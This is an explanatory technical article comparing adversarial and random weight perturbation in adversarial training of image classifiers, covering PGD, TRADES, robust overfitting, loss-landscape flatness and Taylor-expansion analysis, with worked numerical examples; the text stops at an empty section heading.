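# Random versus adversarially chosen weight perturbations in adversarial training

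## What does it mean to perturb a network's weights during adversarial training?

An image classifier is a function $f_w$ that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The numbers $w$ are its weights, and a modern neural network has millions of them. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which moves them in small steps in the direction that lowers a loss. The loss is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Networks trained this way do well on ordinary images but are easy to fool. An attacker who knows the weights can change each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice and make the network give a wrong label with high confidence. These altered images are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training (AT), the most widely used defence, alters the training images to raise the loss and then trains the network on the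 altered images.

Weight perturbation alters the network as well as the images. At each training step, the program shifts the weights slightly, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, applies the update and then removes the shift. In adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the program finds the shift by gradient ascent to raise the loss on the current batch of images. In random weight perturbation (RWP), it draws the shift from a random distribution, usually a Gaussian. The hope in both cases is that training reaches weights where small changes do little harm, and that a network with such weights keeps more of its robustness on unseen images.

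### Training on the worst nearby image

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ it reads

$$\min_w \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\rho(w)$ is the adversarial loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the version of each image within distance $\epsilon$ on which the network has the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights $w$ to minimize $\rho(w)$. Most of the experiments on weight perturbation use the $L_\infty$ norm with $\epsilon=8/255$, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

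Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point in the allowed box around the image and repeats

$$x'\leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\ell(f_w(x'),y))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value that has left the box back to its edge. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, typically with $\eta=2/255$. Each step costs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is why adversarial training is slow.

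Ten steps of a local search may be enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the maxima lay far apart. They granted that isolated higher maxima could exist, and claimed only that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find them. Once the images have been altered, the outer step is ordinary training, which computes the gradient of the loss on those images with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

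A popular variant, TRADES, keeps the clean images in the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, minimize the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack. The common form is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f_w(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x)\,\|\,f_w(x')\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the balance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 5 took robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy from 91.3% down to 81.7%. Weight perturbation fits on top of TRADES as easily as on top of plain AT, since only the loss changes.

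### The robustness that does not carry over

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced AWP in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 with plain AT for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. At the end, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalization gap. They put the corresponding gap for ordinary training, on unaltered images, below 10 points.

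Much of that gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust error, the error under attack, throughout training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while robust training error kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. It also appeared on three other image datasets, most severely on ImageNet, where robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% for $L_\infty$ attacks of size 4/255. This is unusual in deep learning, where training for longer usually doesn't harm test accuracy.

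Early stopping is the remedy for robust overfitting that needs the least compute. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% robust error, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. Weight penalties and the data augmentation methods cutout and mixup, each used alone, did not improve on early stopping.

This is why papers in the area give two numbers per method. The "best" checkpoint is the saved copy of the network with the highest robust test accuracy during training, and the "last" checkpoint is the one at the end. For plain AT on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues report 52.79% at the best checkpoint and 44.44% at the last, against 20-step PGD. A method that only prevents the late decline will raise "last" a great deal and leave "best" unchanged, and early stopping already does that without extra training.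 Raising "best" is harder than preventing the decline.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy also leaks information from the test set. Rice and colleagues measured the effect by holding out 1,000 training images and using those to decide when to stop training. This gave 46.9% robust error, against 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set, so the effect was small in that case. It could still matter when two methods differ by half a percentage point.

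The attack matters too, since a weak attack makes any network look robust. PGD can fail if the network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero and the attack makes no progress. It can also fail if the step size is badly chosen. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to address these failures. It is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, is an existing attack of a different design that also has full access to the network. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network and uses no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on over 50 published classifiers,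 and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure. A gain that appears under PGD but vanishes under AutoAttack probably means only that the network is harder to attack with PGD.

### Why a flat region might help

The weight loss landscape is the adversarial loss $\rho$ as a function of the weights $w$. It has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so Wu and colleagues plot slices of it. They sample a random direction $d$, rescale it to match the size of the network's weights, and plot $g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d)$ as $\alpha$ moves away from zero. The curve is wide and shallow if the landscape is flat, and a steep valley if it is sharp.

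The method runs PGD afresh at every value of $\alpha$. Earlier attempts attacked the network only at $\alpha=0$ and reused the same altered images along the whole slice. Those images fool the shifted weights less well, so the plots understated the loss away from the centre and showed no clear link between flatness and robustness. The link appeared with fresh attacks. The landscape was flat and the gap small up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, after which the landscape became steeper as the gap widened. The same happened with other architectures, datasets and learning rate schedules.

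*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) gives the usual reason to expect flat minima to generalize better. The loss on test images differs somewhat from the loss on training images, and the two are lowest at different weights. If the training loss barely changes around the trained weights, a small mismatch between the two raises the test loss only slightly.

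In a toy example with a single weight, the training loss near its minimum $w_0$ is $\tfrac12 h(w-w_0)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by a distance $s$, then the test loss at $w_0$ is $\tfrac12 hs^2$ above its own minimum, and ten times the curvature makes this gap ten times as large. This assumes that both curves have the same shape and that $s$ does not depend on $h$. Neither has to hold in a real network.

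There are good reasons to be cautious about attributing test robustness to flatness. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, but not the highest test robustness, because training had stopped at about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, some 20 points below where it would have ended. Test robustness is training robustness minus the gap between the two, so a flat region helps only if the network there also fits the training images well. Even in ordinary training, flat networks don't always generalize well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studied two-layer networks and found settings where flatness provably implies good generalization, and others where some of the flattest networks generalize badly. In some of the latter, algorithms that seek flatness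 still generalized well, which suggests that something besides flatness was responsible.

### The two objectives

With $\rho$ as above, the two methods aim at

$$\text{AWP:}\;\; \min_w\,\max_{v\in V}\,\rho(w+v)\qquad\qquad \text{RWP:}\;\; \min_w\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\rho(w+v)\big],$$

where $v$ is the weight shift, $V$ is a small ball of allowed shifts and $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over random draws. Both still contain the attack on the images, inside $\rho$. AWP therefore has two maximizations, and they differ in kind: every image gets its own worst alteration, while a single weight shift has to serve for the whole batch.

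If the random shifts stay inside $V$, their average loss cannot exceed the maximum loss over $V$, so a network that does well on the AWP objective must also do well on the RWP objective. The converse fails because the loss could be steep in only a few of millions of directions, which random draws would rarely reveal. The main question in comparing the two methods is whether steepness in those few directions is related to test robustness.

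Theory does not settle it. Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a kind of statistical guarantee on the error of a network with random noise in its weights. With Gaussian noise $u$ the bound has the form

$$\text{expected robust error}\;\le\;\rho(w)+\big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big\}+\text{a complexity term}.$$

The term in braces is the average rise in loss under random shifts, which is what RWP targets. The AWP paper then minimizes the maximum rise instead, on the grounds that an average is never larger than a maximum. Read literally, this argument supports random perturbation at least as directly as adversarial perturbation. The case for AWP therefore has to rest on experiments, and in the paper's own experiments, AWP raised test robustness while random noise hardly did.

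In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for ordinary training whose objective is closely related to AWP's. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) minimizes the largest loss on unattacked images within a fixed radius of the weights. It approximates that maximum with a single gradient step, so each update needs two backward passes, one to find the weight shift and one to compute the update.

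The abbreviation RWP refers to two different methods, so a column headed RWP in a table of results may refer to either. *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation* (2022) uses it for random weight perturbation in ordinary training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) uses it for "robust weight perturbation", which regulates how far the weight perturbation goes, with a criterion based on the classification loss of the adversarial examples.

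### Measuring the size of a shift

The length of $v$ alone is a poor measure of how large a shift is, because weights on many different scales can produce the same predictions. Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 doesn't change any prediction.

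If the two layers' weight vectors each have length 5, and training may shift each by 0.1, that shift is 2% of each layer. After the rescaling, the lengths are 50 and 0.5, so the same shift is 0.2% of one layer and 20% of the other, though the network computes exactly what it did before. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of rescaling can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp, by several common measures, without changing any predictions. Stutz and colleagues found that rescaling an adversarially trained network in one direction lowered the largest curvature of the loss from 1,990 to 505, and rescaling it in the other raised it to 7,936, while robustness did not change.

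The remedy of Wu and colleagues is to limit the shift $v_l$ in each layer $l$ relative to that layer's weights $w_l$:

$$\|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the maximum size of the shift in each layer, relative to that layer's length. In the example, $\gamma=0.02$ allows a shift of 0.1 in each layer before the rescaling and shifts of 1 and 0.01 after it, which produce the same set of perturbed networks. A relative limit also accounts for differences in scale between trained layers. In most of the AWP experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.005, so the shift is at most half a percent of each layer's length.

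With a common unit of size, we can compare random and adversarial perturbations of equal size to test whether direction matters. Random noise can also use a different $\gamma$ from AWP, so a second question is whether larger or better-shaped noise can match the adversarially chosen direction. A third is whether any benefit of AWP justifies its extra compute, since a random draw needs no gradient, while AWP needs at least one more forward and backward pass per update, on top of the ten that PGD-10 already takes.

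## How is each kind of weight perturbation computed?

AWP and RWP both compute the gradient at the shifted weights $w+v$ and apply the update to $w$. They differ in how they compute $v$, and often in whether they compute it before or after attacking the images.

### One training step with AWP

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* sets out the procedure for AT-AWP, which is plain AT with AWP added. Each training step begins with $v=0$ and a batch of $m$ images. The program runs PGD-10 on them, which gives the altered images $x_i'$. It then holds these images fixed and computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights:

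$$g=\nabla_{v}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

Ordinary training moves the weights against this gradient. AWP first moves them along it, one layer at a time. If $g_l$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $l$, the weight step is

$$v_l\leftarrow\Pi_\gamma\Big(v_l+\eta_2\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}\,\|w_l\|\Big).$$

Dividing by $\|g_l\|$ keeps only the direction of the gradient, and multiplying by $\|w_l\|$ makes the step proportional to the length of the layer's weight vector. The projection $\Pi_\gamma$ shrinks $v_l$ to length $\gamma\|w_l\|$ if it is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

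The default step size is $\eta_2=\gamma/(A\cdot K_2)$. Here $K_2$ is the number of weight steps, and $A$ is the number of times the program alternates between attacking the images and shifting the weights. Both are 1 by default, so the whole calculation reduces to

$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$

This shift has length $\gamma\|w_l\|$, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The same is true with more steps, because $A\cdot K_2$ steps of length $\gamma\|w_l\|/(A\cdot K_2)$ add up to at most $\gamma\|w_l\|$. The projection only matters with a larger step size.

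The formula exactly solves a simplified problem. Over a small enough region, the loss is nearly linear in the weights, so a shift $v$ raises it by about $\sum_l g_l\cdot v_l$. If each layer's shift has its own length limit, this sum is largest when every $v_l$ points along $g_l$ at full length. SAM solves the same problem with one limit $r$ for the whole network. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives SAM's shift as $r\,g/\|g\|$. Layers with larger gradients therefore move further in SAM, while AWP moves every layer by the same fraction of its length, regardless of its gradient's size.

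The last part of the step computes the update gradient at the shifted weights, applies it and removes the shift:

$$w\leftarrow(w+v)-\eta_3\,\nabla_{w+v}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)-v,$$

where $\eta_3$ is the learning rate. The $v$ at the start and the $v$ at the end cancel, so the shift affects training only through the point at which the program evaluates the gradient.

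With $A=1$, the program attacks the images only at the unshifted weights, then uses those same images for the weight step and the update. This is a shortcut, because $\rho(w+v)$ in the AWP objective includes an attack on the shifted network. Wu and colleagues had criticised the same shortcut in earlier plots of the weight loss landscape. It probably does less harm in training, because the shift is only about half a percent of each layer's weight norm. With $A=2$, the program attacks the images again at the shifted weights and takes another weight step, but the update still uses images that match the previous shift, not the final one.

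When AWP is combined with TRADES, the attack on the images maximizes only the KL term, which measures the change in the prediction, but the weight step increases the full TRADES loss, which also includes the loss on clean images. The weight perturbation is therefore chosen to reduce clean accuracy as well as robustness.

### Warm-up epochs in published code

In the paper's pseudo-code, the weight shift applies from the first training step, but some published implementations allow a delay. The documentation for *art.defences.trainer* in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an independent software library, lists an AWP trainer with a "warmup" parameter, which sets the number of epochs before weight perturbation starts. The trainer also takes a second network, the "proxy", in which it calculates the weight shift.

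Two research repositories have a similar warm-up option. *A2 efficient automated attacker for boosting adversarial training* takes its basic code from AWP, and its example command sets the AWP warm-up to 200. If that run lasts the usual 200 epochs, this setting turns AWP off throughout. *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, by the GitHub user yj373, gives an example command for a later variant of AWP that sets the warm-up to 5 in a 200-epoch run.

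A warm-up of a few epochs probably matters little, because in plain AT the robust generalization gap stays small until about epoch 100. A long warm-up could matter a lot, so anyone comparing two AT-AWP results should check the warm-up length as well as $\gamma$.

### One training step with RWP

RWP draws the shift from a Gaussian and then updates the weights as AWP does:

$$v\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta_3\,\nabla_{w+v}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

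This leaves several things open, and two experiments that both use "random noise" may differ in all of them.

**How to scale the noise.** The simplest choice is isotropic noise, $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$, which has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. Its size relative to the weights therefore varies between layers. With $\sigma=0.01$, the noise is about 10% of the typical weight size in a layer where that size is 0.1, and about 50% where it is 0.02. This relative size also changes under the rescaling of ReLU layers described earlier.

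Li and colleagues scale the noise by filter instead. A filter is the group of weights in a convolutional layer that produces one output channel. Their reason is that many networks use batch normalization, which standardizes each channel, so that making a filter's weights larger or smaller need not change the loss. They draw

$$v\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,\;\sigma^2\,\mathrm{diag}(\|w^{(1)}\|^2,\dots,\|w^{(k)}\|^2)\big),$$

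where $w^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th filter. The $\sigma$ in this formula is not the relative size $\gamma$. Every weight in filter $j$ receives noise of standard deviation $\sigma\|w^{(j)}\|$, so a filter with $n_j$ weights shifts by about $\sigma\sqrt{n_j}$ of its length. Read literally, $\sigma=0.01$ gives a relative shift of 0.24 for a 3×3 filter over 64 input channels (576 weights) and 0.68 for one over 512 channels (4,608 weights).

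To fix the relative size exactly, the program can draw a Gaussian vector $z_l$ for each layer and rescale it:

$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{z_l}{\|z_l\|}.$$

This is the default AWP formula with noise in place of the gradient, so it is the cleanest test of whether direction matters. Wu and colleagues rescale random directions this way, filter by filter, to plot the loss landscape. In their comparison of AWP with RWP, they report $\gamma$ for the noise but not whether they scaled it by layer or by filter. Scaling by layer, unlike scaling by filter, spreads the noise evenly over the layer's weights, so filters with small weights move by a larger fraction of their length.

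One random draw of the weight perturbation per batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient of the average loss, and averaging over several draws gives a better one. Each extra draw requires another gradient, and another attack if the program attacks the noisy network. Li and colleagues call one earlier scheme, Gaussian model perturbation, inefficient for this reason. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses one draw per batch when attacking the images, on the grounds that an epoch contains many batches. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, an epoch has 391 draws, and 200 epochs have about 78,000.

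The program has to keep drawing new random shifts. If it used one fixed shift $v_0$ throughout, it would be training a network with weights $w+v_0$ in the ordinary way. The shift would do nothing to favor flat regions, and removing it at the end would move the network away from the weights that had been trained.

The RWP objective is the average of $\rho(w+v)$, and $\rho$ includes the attack, so the images should fool the noisy network. This requires no extra computation, because the noise can be drawn before the images are altered. The program shifts the weights first and then runs PGD-10, as Jin and colleagues do. AWP can't use this order because it needs altered images to compute the weight gradient.

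A program could also generate the adversarial images against the unshifted network and add the noise afterwards, which is AWP's default order. The larger the noise, the less effective these images would be against the noisy network. This may not matter at a relative size of 0.005, but researchers have tried RWP at sizes a hundred times larger.

Jin and colleagues modify RWP by replacing the noisy update with a Taylor expansion. They also combine it with AWP by applying the random noise to weights that AWP has already updated.

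### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has a single layer with two weights, $w=(3,4)$, and that for a fixed batch of altered images the loss is

$$L(w)=2(w_1-2)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2.$$

At $w$, the loss is 6.5 and the gradient is $(4,3)$. Both the weight vector and the gradient have length 5. With $\gamma=0.02$, the shift has length $0.02\times5=0.1$.

AWP shifts the weights along the gradient, by $0.1\times(4,3)/5=(0.08,0.06)$. For RWP, suppose the Gaussian draw is $(-1.2,0.9)$, which has length 1.5. Rescaling it to length 0.1 gives $(-0.08,0.06)$. The opposite draw is equally likely, so the table includes it too.

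| Shift | Loss at the shifted weights | Gradient at the shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5000 | (4.00, 3.00) |
| AWP: (0.08, 0.06) | 7.0146 | (4.32, 3.06) |
| Random: (−0.08, 0.06) | 6.3746 | (3.68, 3.06) |
| Opposite random: (0.08, −0.06) | 6.6546 | (4.32, 2.94) |

The AWP shift raises the loss by 0.51. The first random shift lowers it by 0.13 and the opposite shift raises it by 0.15, so the two random shifts raise it by about 0.015 on average.

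Training uses the values in the last column. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain training moves the weights from $(3,4)$ to $(2.600,3.700)$, AWP moves them to $(2.568,3.694)$, and RWP with the first draw moves them to $(2.632,3.694)$. AWP adds 0.32 to the gradient of the first weight and 0.06 to that of the second, because the loss curves four times as sharply in the first. The gradients for the two random draws average to the plain gradient, $(4,3)$, so the noise has no effect on average in this example, where the curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network, the curvature varies with the weights, and random noise pushes training towards weights where it is lower.

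### How hard does AWP maximize?

By default, AWP computes the weight shift with one gradient step. Wu and colleagues tested whether a more thorough search would work better, using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 attacked by 20-step PGD. With a single alternation, 1, 5 and 10 weight steps gave almost the same test robustness. With a single weight step, one alternation reached 55.39%, against 52.79% for plain AT at its best checkpoint. Two or three alternations improved on this only slightly and took much more compute. Measuring the size of the shift with the $L_1$ norm instead of the $L_2$ norm also made almost no difference.

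"Worst-case" weight perturbation is usually a single normalized gradient step, computed on adversarial images generated against the unperturbed network. This step isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the allowed size, and Wu and colleagues leave any theoretical guarantee for the maximization to later work.

Extra steps may not improve robustness because a single step already comes close to the maximum loss. In the two-weight example, the highest loss within distance 0.1 is 7.0148, and one gradient step reaches 7.0146. A real network's loss is far less regular, but it may still be close to linear within half a percent of each layer's length. It's also possible that more steps find higher losses but training on them doesn't help. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations because it reports test robustness, not the loss each search reached. The default step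 size also shrinks as the number of steps grows, so ten steps can find a better direction than one but can't move the weights farther.

Some evidence suggests that a stronger weight perturbation isn't always better. At $\gamma=0.02$, Wu and colleagues obtained their flattest landscape and smallest robust generalization gap, but robustness fell on both training and test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* argues that worst-case weight perturbation undermines the gain in robustness. However, yj373's example command sets $K_2$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 0.0125, so not everyone uses a single small step.

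Wu and colleagues report the same headline figure of 55.39% for AT-AWP with $\gamma=0.01$ in one place and $\gamma=0.005$ in another, so the size of the weight perturbation behind it is uncertain. Anyone reproducing the result should try both values.

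## Why does a random step change the loss so much less than a gradient step?

In a network with millions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a short random step barely moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near the current weights by its slope and curvature, shows how large the difference is.

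### The loss after each kind of step

Let $L(w)$ be the average loss on a fixed batch of altered images, $g$ its gradient, $H$ its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) and $d$ the number of weights. After a short shift $v$,

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+g\cdot v+\tfrac12\,v^\top Hv.$$

A gradient step of length $r$ is $v=r\,g/\|g\|$, which raises the loss by about

$$r\|g\|+\frac{r^2}{2}\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{g^\top Hg}{\|g\|^2},$$

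where $\kappa$ is the curvature along the gradient.

A random step of the same length is $v=ru$, where $u$ is a Gaussian draw divided by its own length. Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, $g\cdot v$ averages to zero. For the curvature term, the squares of the $d$ entries of $u$ add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages $1/d$. The product of two different entries averages zero, because flipping the sign of one entry gives an equally likely draw. Only the diagonal of $H$ is left, and the expected rise is

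$$\frac{r^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$, equals the sum of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along $d$ perpendicular directions. So $\mathrm{tr}(H)/d$ is the average curvature over all directions. If a few directions are strongly curved and millions are nearly flat, this average is tiny.

A single draw does have some first-order effect, whose size depends on the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $g$. By symmetry, this cosine has the same distribution as any one entry of $u$, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$. With 10 million weights, the standard deviation is about 0.0003, so a typical random direction is within 0.02 degrees of perpendicular to the gradient.

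The same argument works layer by layer for shifts of relative size $\gamma$. The first-order rise in loss under AWP is $\gamma\sum_l\|w_l\|\|g_l\|$. The expected rise under random shifts is $\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_l\|w_l\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_l)/d_l$, where $H_l$ is layer $l$'s block of the Hessian and $d_l$ is its number of weights. Terms that mix two layers average to zero because the draws are independent.

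These formulas keep the altered images fixed. A perfect attack on the shifted network would find images with at least as high a loss, so the full adversarial loss rises by at least the amount the formulas give.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a network has 10 million weights, a gradient of length 1, a curvature of 100 along the gradient and a Hessian trace of 10,000. These numbers are invented, though the number of weights is close to that of a ResNet-18. A gradient step of length 0.05 raises the loss by

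$$0.05\times1+\tfrac12\times0.05^2\times100=0.05+0.125=0.175.$$

The expected rise in loss for a random step of length $R$ is $R^2\times10{,}000/(2\times10{,}000{,}000)=R^2/2000$. An expected rise of 0.175 requires an $R$ of about 18.7, which is about 370 times the length of the gradient step.

| | Gradient step, length 0.05 | Random step, length 0.05 | Random step, length 18.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
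| First-order change | 0.05 | about ±0.000016 | about ±0.006 |
| Curvature term | 0.125 | 0.00000125 on average | 0.175 on average |
| Typical change per weight | 0.000016 | 0.000016 | 0.006 |

At length 0.05, the first-order change from a single random draw is more than ten times the average rise, so a random step lowers the loss nearly as often as it raises it. At length 18.7, the average rise dominates, even though each of the 10 million weights moves by only about 0.006.

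The factor of 370 is specific to this step length. Setting the two rises equal gives

$$\frac{R}{r}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{\mathrm{tr}(H)}\Big(\frac{2\|g\|}{r}+\kappa\Big)}.$$

The ratio is about 707 for a gradient step of 0.005 and about 346 for a gradient step of 0.1. Random steps compare worse when the gradient step is shorter, because the slope term shrinks in proportion to the step's length, while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to the length squared.

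### Measured loss increases

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares random and adversarial (AWP) weight shifts on a PreAct ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues found that random shifts had an obvious effect on the adversarial loss only at $\gamma=1$, where the noise has the same length as the weight vector. At smaller sizes the loss stayed close to that of the unshifted network. An AWP shift at $\gamma=0.005$ gave a much higher loss than any of the random shifts, although the largest of those was 200 times its size. A random shift would therefore have to be more than 200 times as large as the AWP shift to raise the loss equally.

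Stutz and colleagues tested both kinds of weight perturbation on their adversarially trained ResNet-18, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ten random shifts of relative size 0.5 raised the robust loss by 1.21 on average, while the worst of ten adversarial shifts of relative size 0.00075 raised it by 6.48. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. The random shifts were 667 times as large but raised the loss less than a fifth as much. If the loss kept growing with the square of the shift's size, a random shift would need a relative size of about 1.16 to match the adversarial increase, or roughly 1,500 times the adversarial size.

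That figure is a rough extrapolation, and it overstates the advantage of AWP's single gradient step. Stutz and colleagues used several steps of PGD on the weights and images jointly, with a separate weight shift for each batch. They also trained the network without early stopping, and its loss landscape had become much sharper by the end.

The gap also occurs without adversarial training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then applied random and gradient-based shifts to its weights and computed the mean loss over the training set. The random shifts had to be roughly 100 times longer than the gradient-based ones to reach a similar loss.

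In all three experiments, the factor is therefore in the hundreds or more. They don't test the Taylor formula closely, because that would require the gradient norm, the trace and both loss increases for the same network. The approximation is also doubtful for the largest perturbations. At $\gamma=1$, a random perturbation is as long as the weight vector and nearly perpendicular to it, so about half of the squared length of the resulting weight vector is noise.

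### Which sharpness does each objective penalize?

So far the comparison has been at one fixed set of weights, but training also selects among different sets, and the two objectives can favor different ones. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) derives which weights are favored under three kinds of shift, all of length $r$, as $r$ becomes very small. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the slope term disappears and the selection depends on the curvature.

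| Shift | Rise in loss near a minimum | Minima that the objective favours |
|---|---|---|
| The worst of all shifts | $r^2\lambda_1/2$ | Those with the smallest top eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ |
| A random shift, on average | $r^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2d)$ | Those with the smallest trace |
| A shift along the gradient | $r^2\lambda_{\min}/2$ at its lowest | Those with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ |

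A loss with two curved directions might have one minimum with curvatures 10 and 1 and another with curvatures 6 and 6. The second is better under the worst-case objective because its largest curvature is 6 rather than 10, but the first is better under the average objective because its curvatures sum to 11 rather than 12.

The last row of the table is surprising because SAM uses the gradient to approximate the worst direction. Very close to a minimum, the gradient can point along any of the curved directions, depending on where the weights are relative to the minimum. An optimizer that fully minimized the loss after a gradient step would therefore move the weights to a point where the gradient lies along the flattest curved direction, because a step in that direction raises the loss least.

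SAM doesn't do this, because it treats the shift as a constant when it computes the update, as does AWP. Wen and colleagues proved that SAM on the full training set still reduces $\lambda_1$. Near a minimum, the shift adds a push proportional to the curvature in each direction. The weights then oscillate across the minimum along the direction of highest curvature, which keeps the gradient pointing that way.

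The result changes if each batch contains a single example. In their setting, once the network fits an example exactly, the loss on that example curves in only one direction. Its largest eigenvalue is then also its trace, and averaging over examples gives the trace for the whole training set. SAM with a batch size of 1 therefore penalizes the same quantity as random noise. Wen and colleagues illustrated both results with a toy loss that has four weights, $a$, $b$, $s$ and $t$:

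$$P(a,b)\,s^2+Q(a,b)\,t^2,\qquad P>Q>0.$$

Every point with $s=t=0$ is a minimum, and $P$ and $Q$ set the two curvatures there. Full-batch SAM moved to the minimum with the smallest $P$, and SAM with single-example batches moved to the one with the smallest $P+Q$. Gradient descent on the loss measured after a gradient step moved to the one with the smallest $Q$.

It's hard to say where AWP falls between these cases, because adversarial training typically uses batches of 128, and Wen and colleagues leave batch sizes between 1 and the full training set as an open problem. They show that with more than one example per batch, the gradient can't always line up with the steepest direction of every batch. Their proofs also assume very small steps and minima that form a smooth connected surface, and the single-example result assumes a loss that is lowest when the output equals the label exactly.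 Adversarial training doesn't come close to fitting the labels this well; in the earlier example, it reached only 84% robust accuracy on the training images. The gradient on each batch is therefore not zero, so AWP also penalizes the gradient's length through the term $r\|g\|$, while random noise has no such term on average.

*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) splits the trace into a Gauss-Newton part, which comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, and a second part, which comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. In its experiments, penalizing only the Gauss-Newton part consistently improved generalization more than weight noise or a penalty on the whole trace did. The second part vanishes when the network fits every example perfectly, because the loss is then flat with respect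 to the outputs. It probably doesn't vanish under adversarial training, so random noise may penalize some curvature that is not worth reducing.

Penalizing one kind of sharpness can also reduce another. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained networks for analog hardware, which introduces random errors into the weights. In training on unattacked images, SAM gave higher test accuracy than RWP when these errors were small, even though they were random. SAM did poorly when the errors were large.

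### The formal link between the maximum and the average

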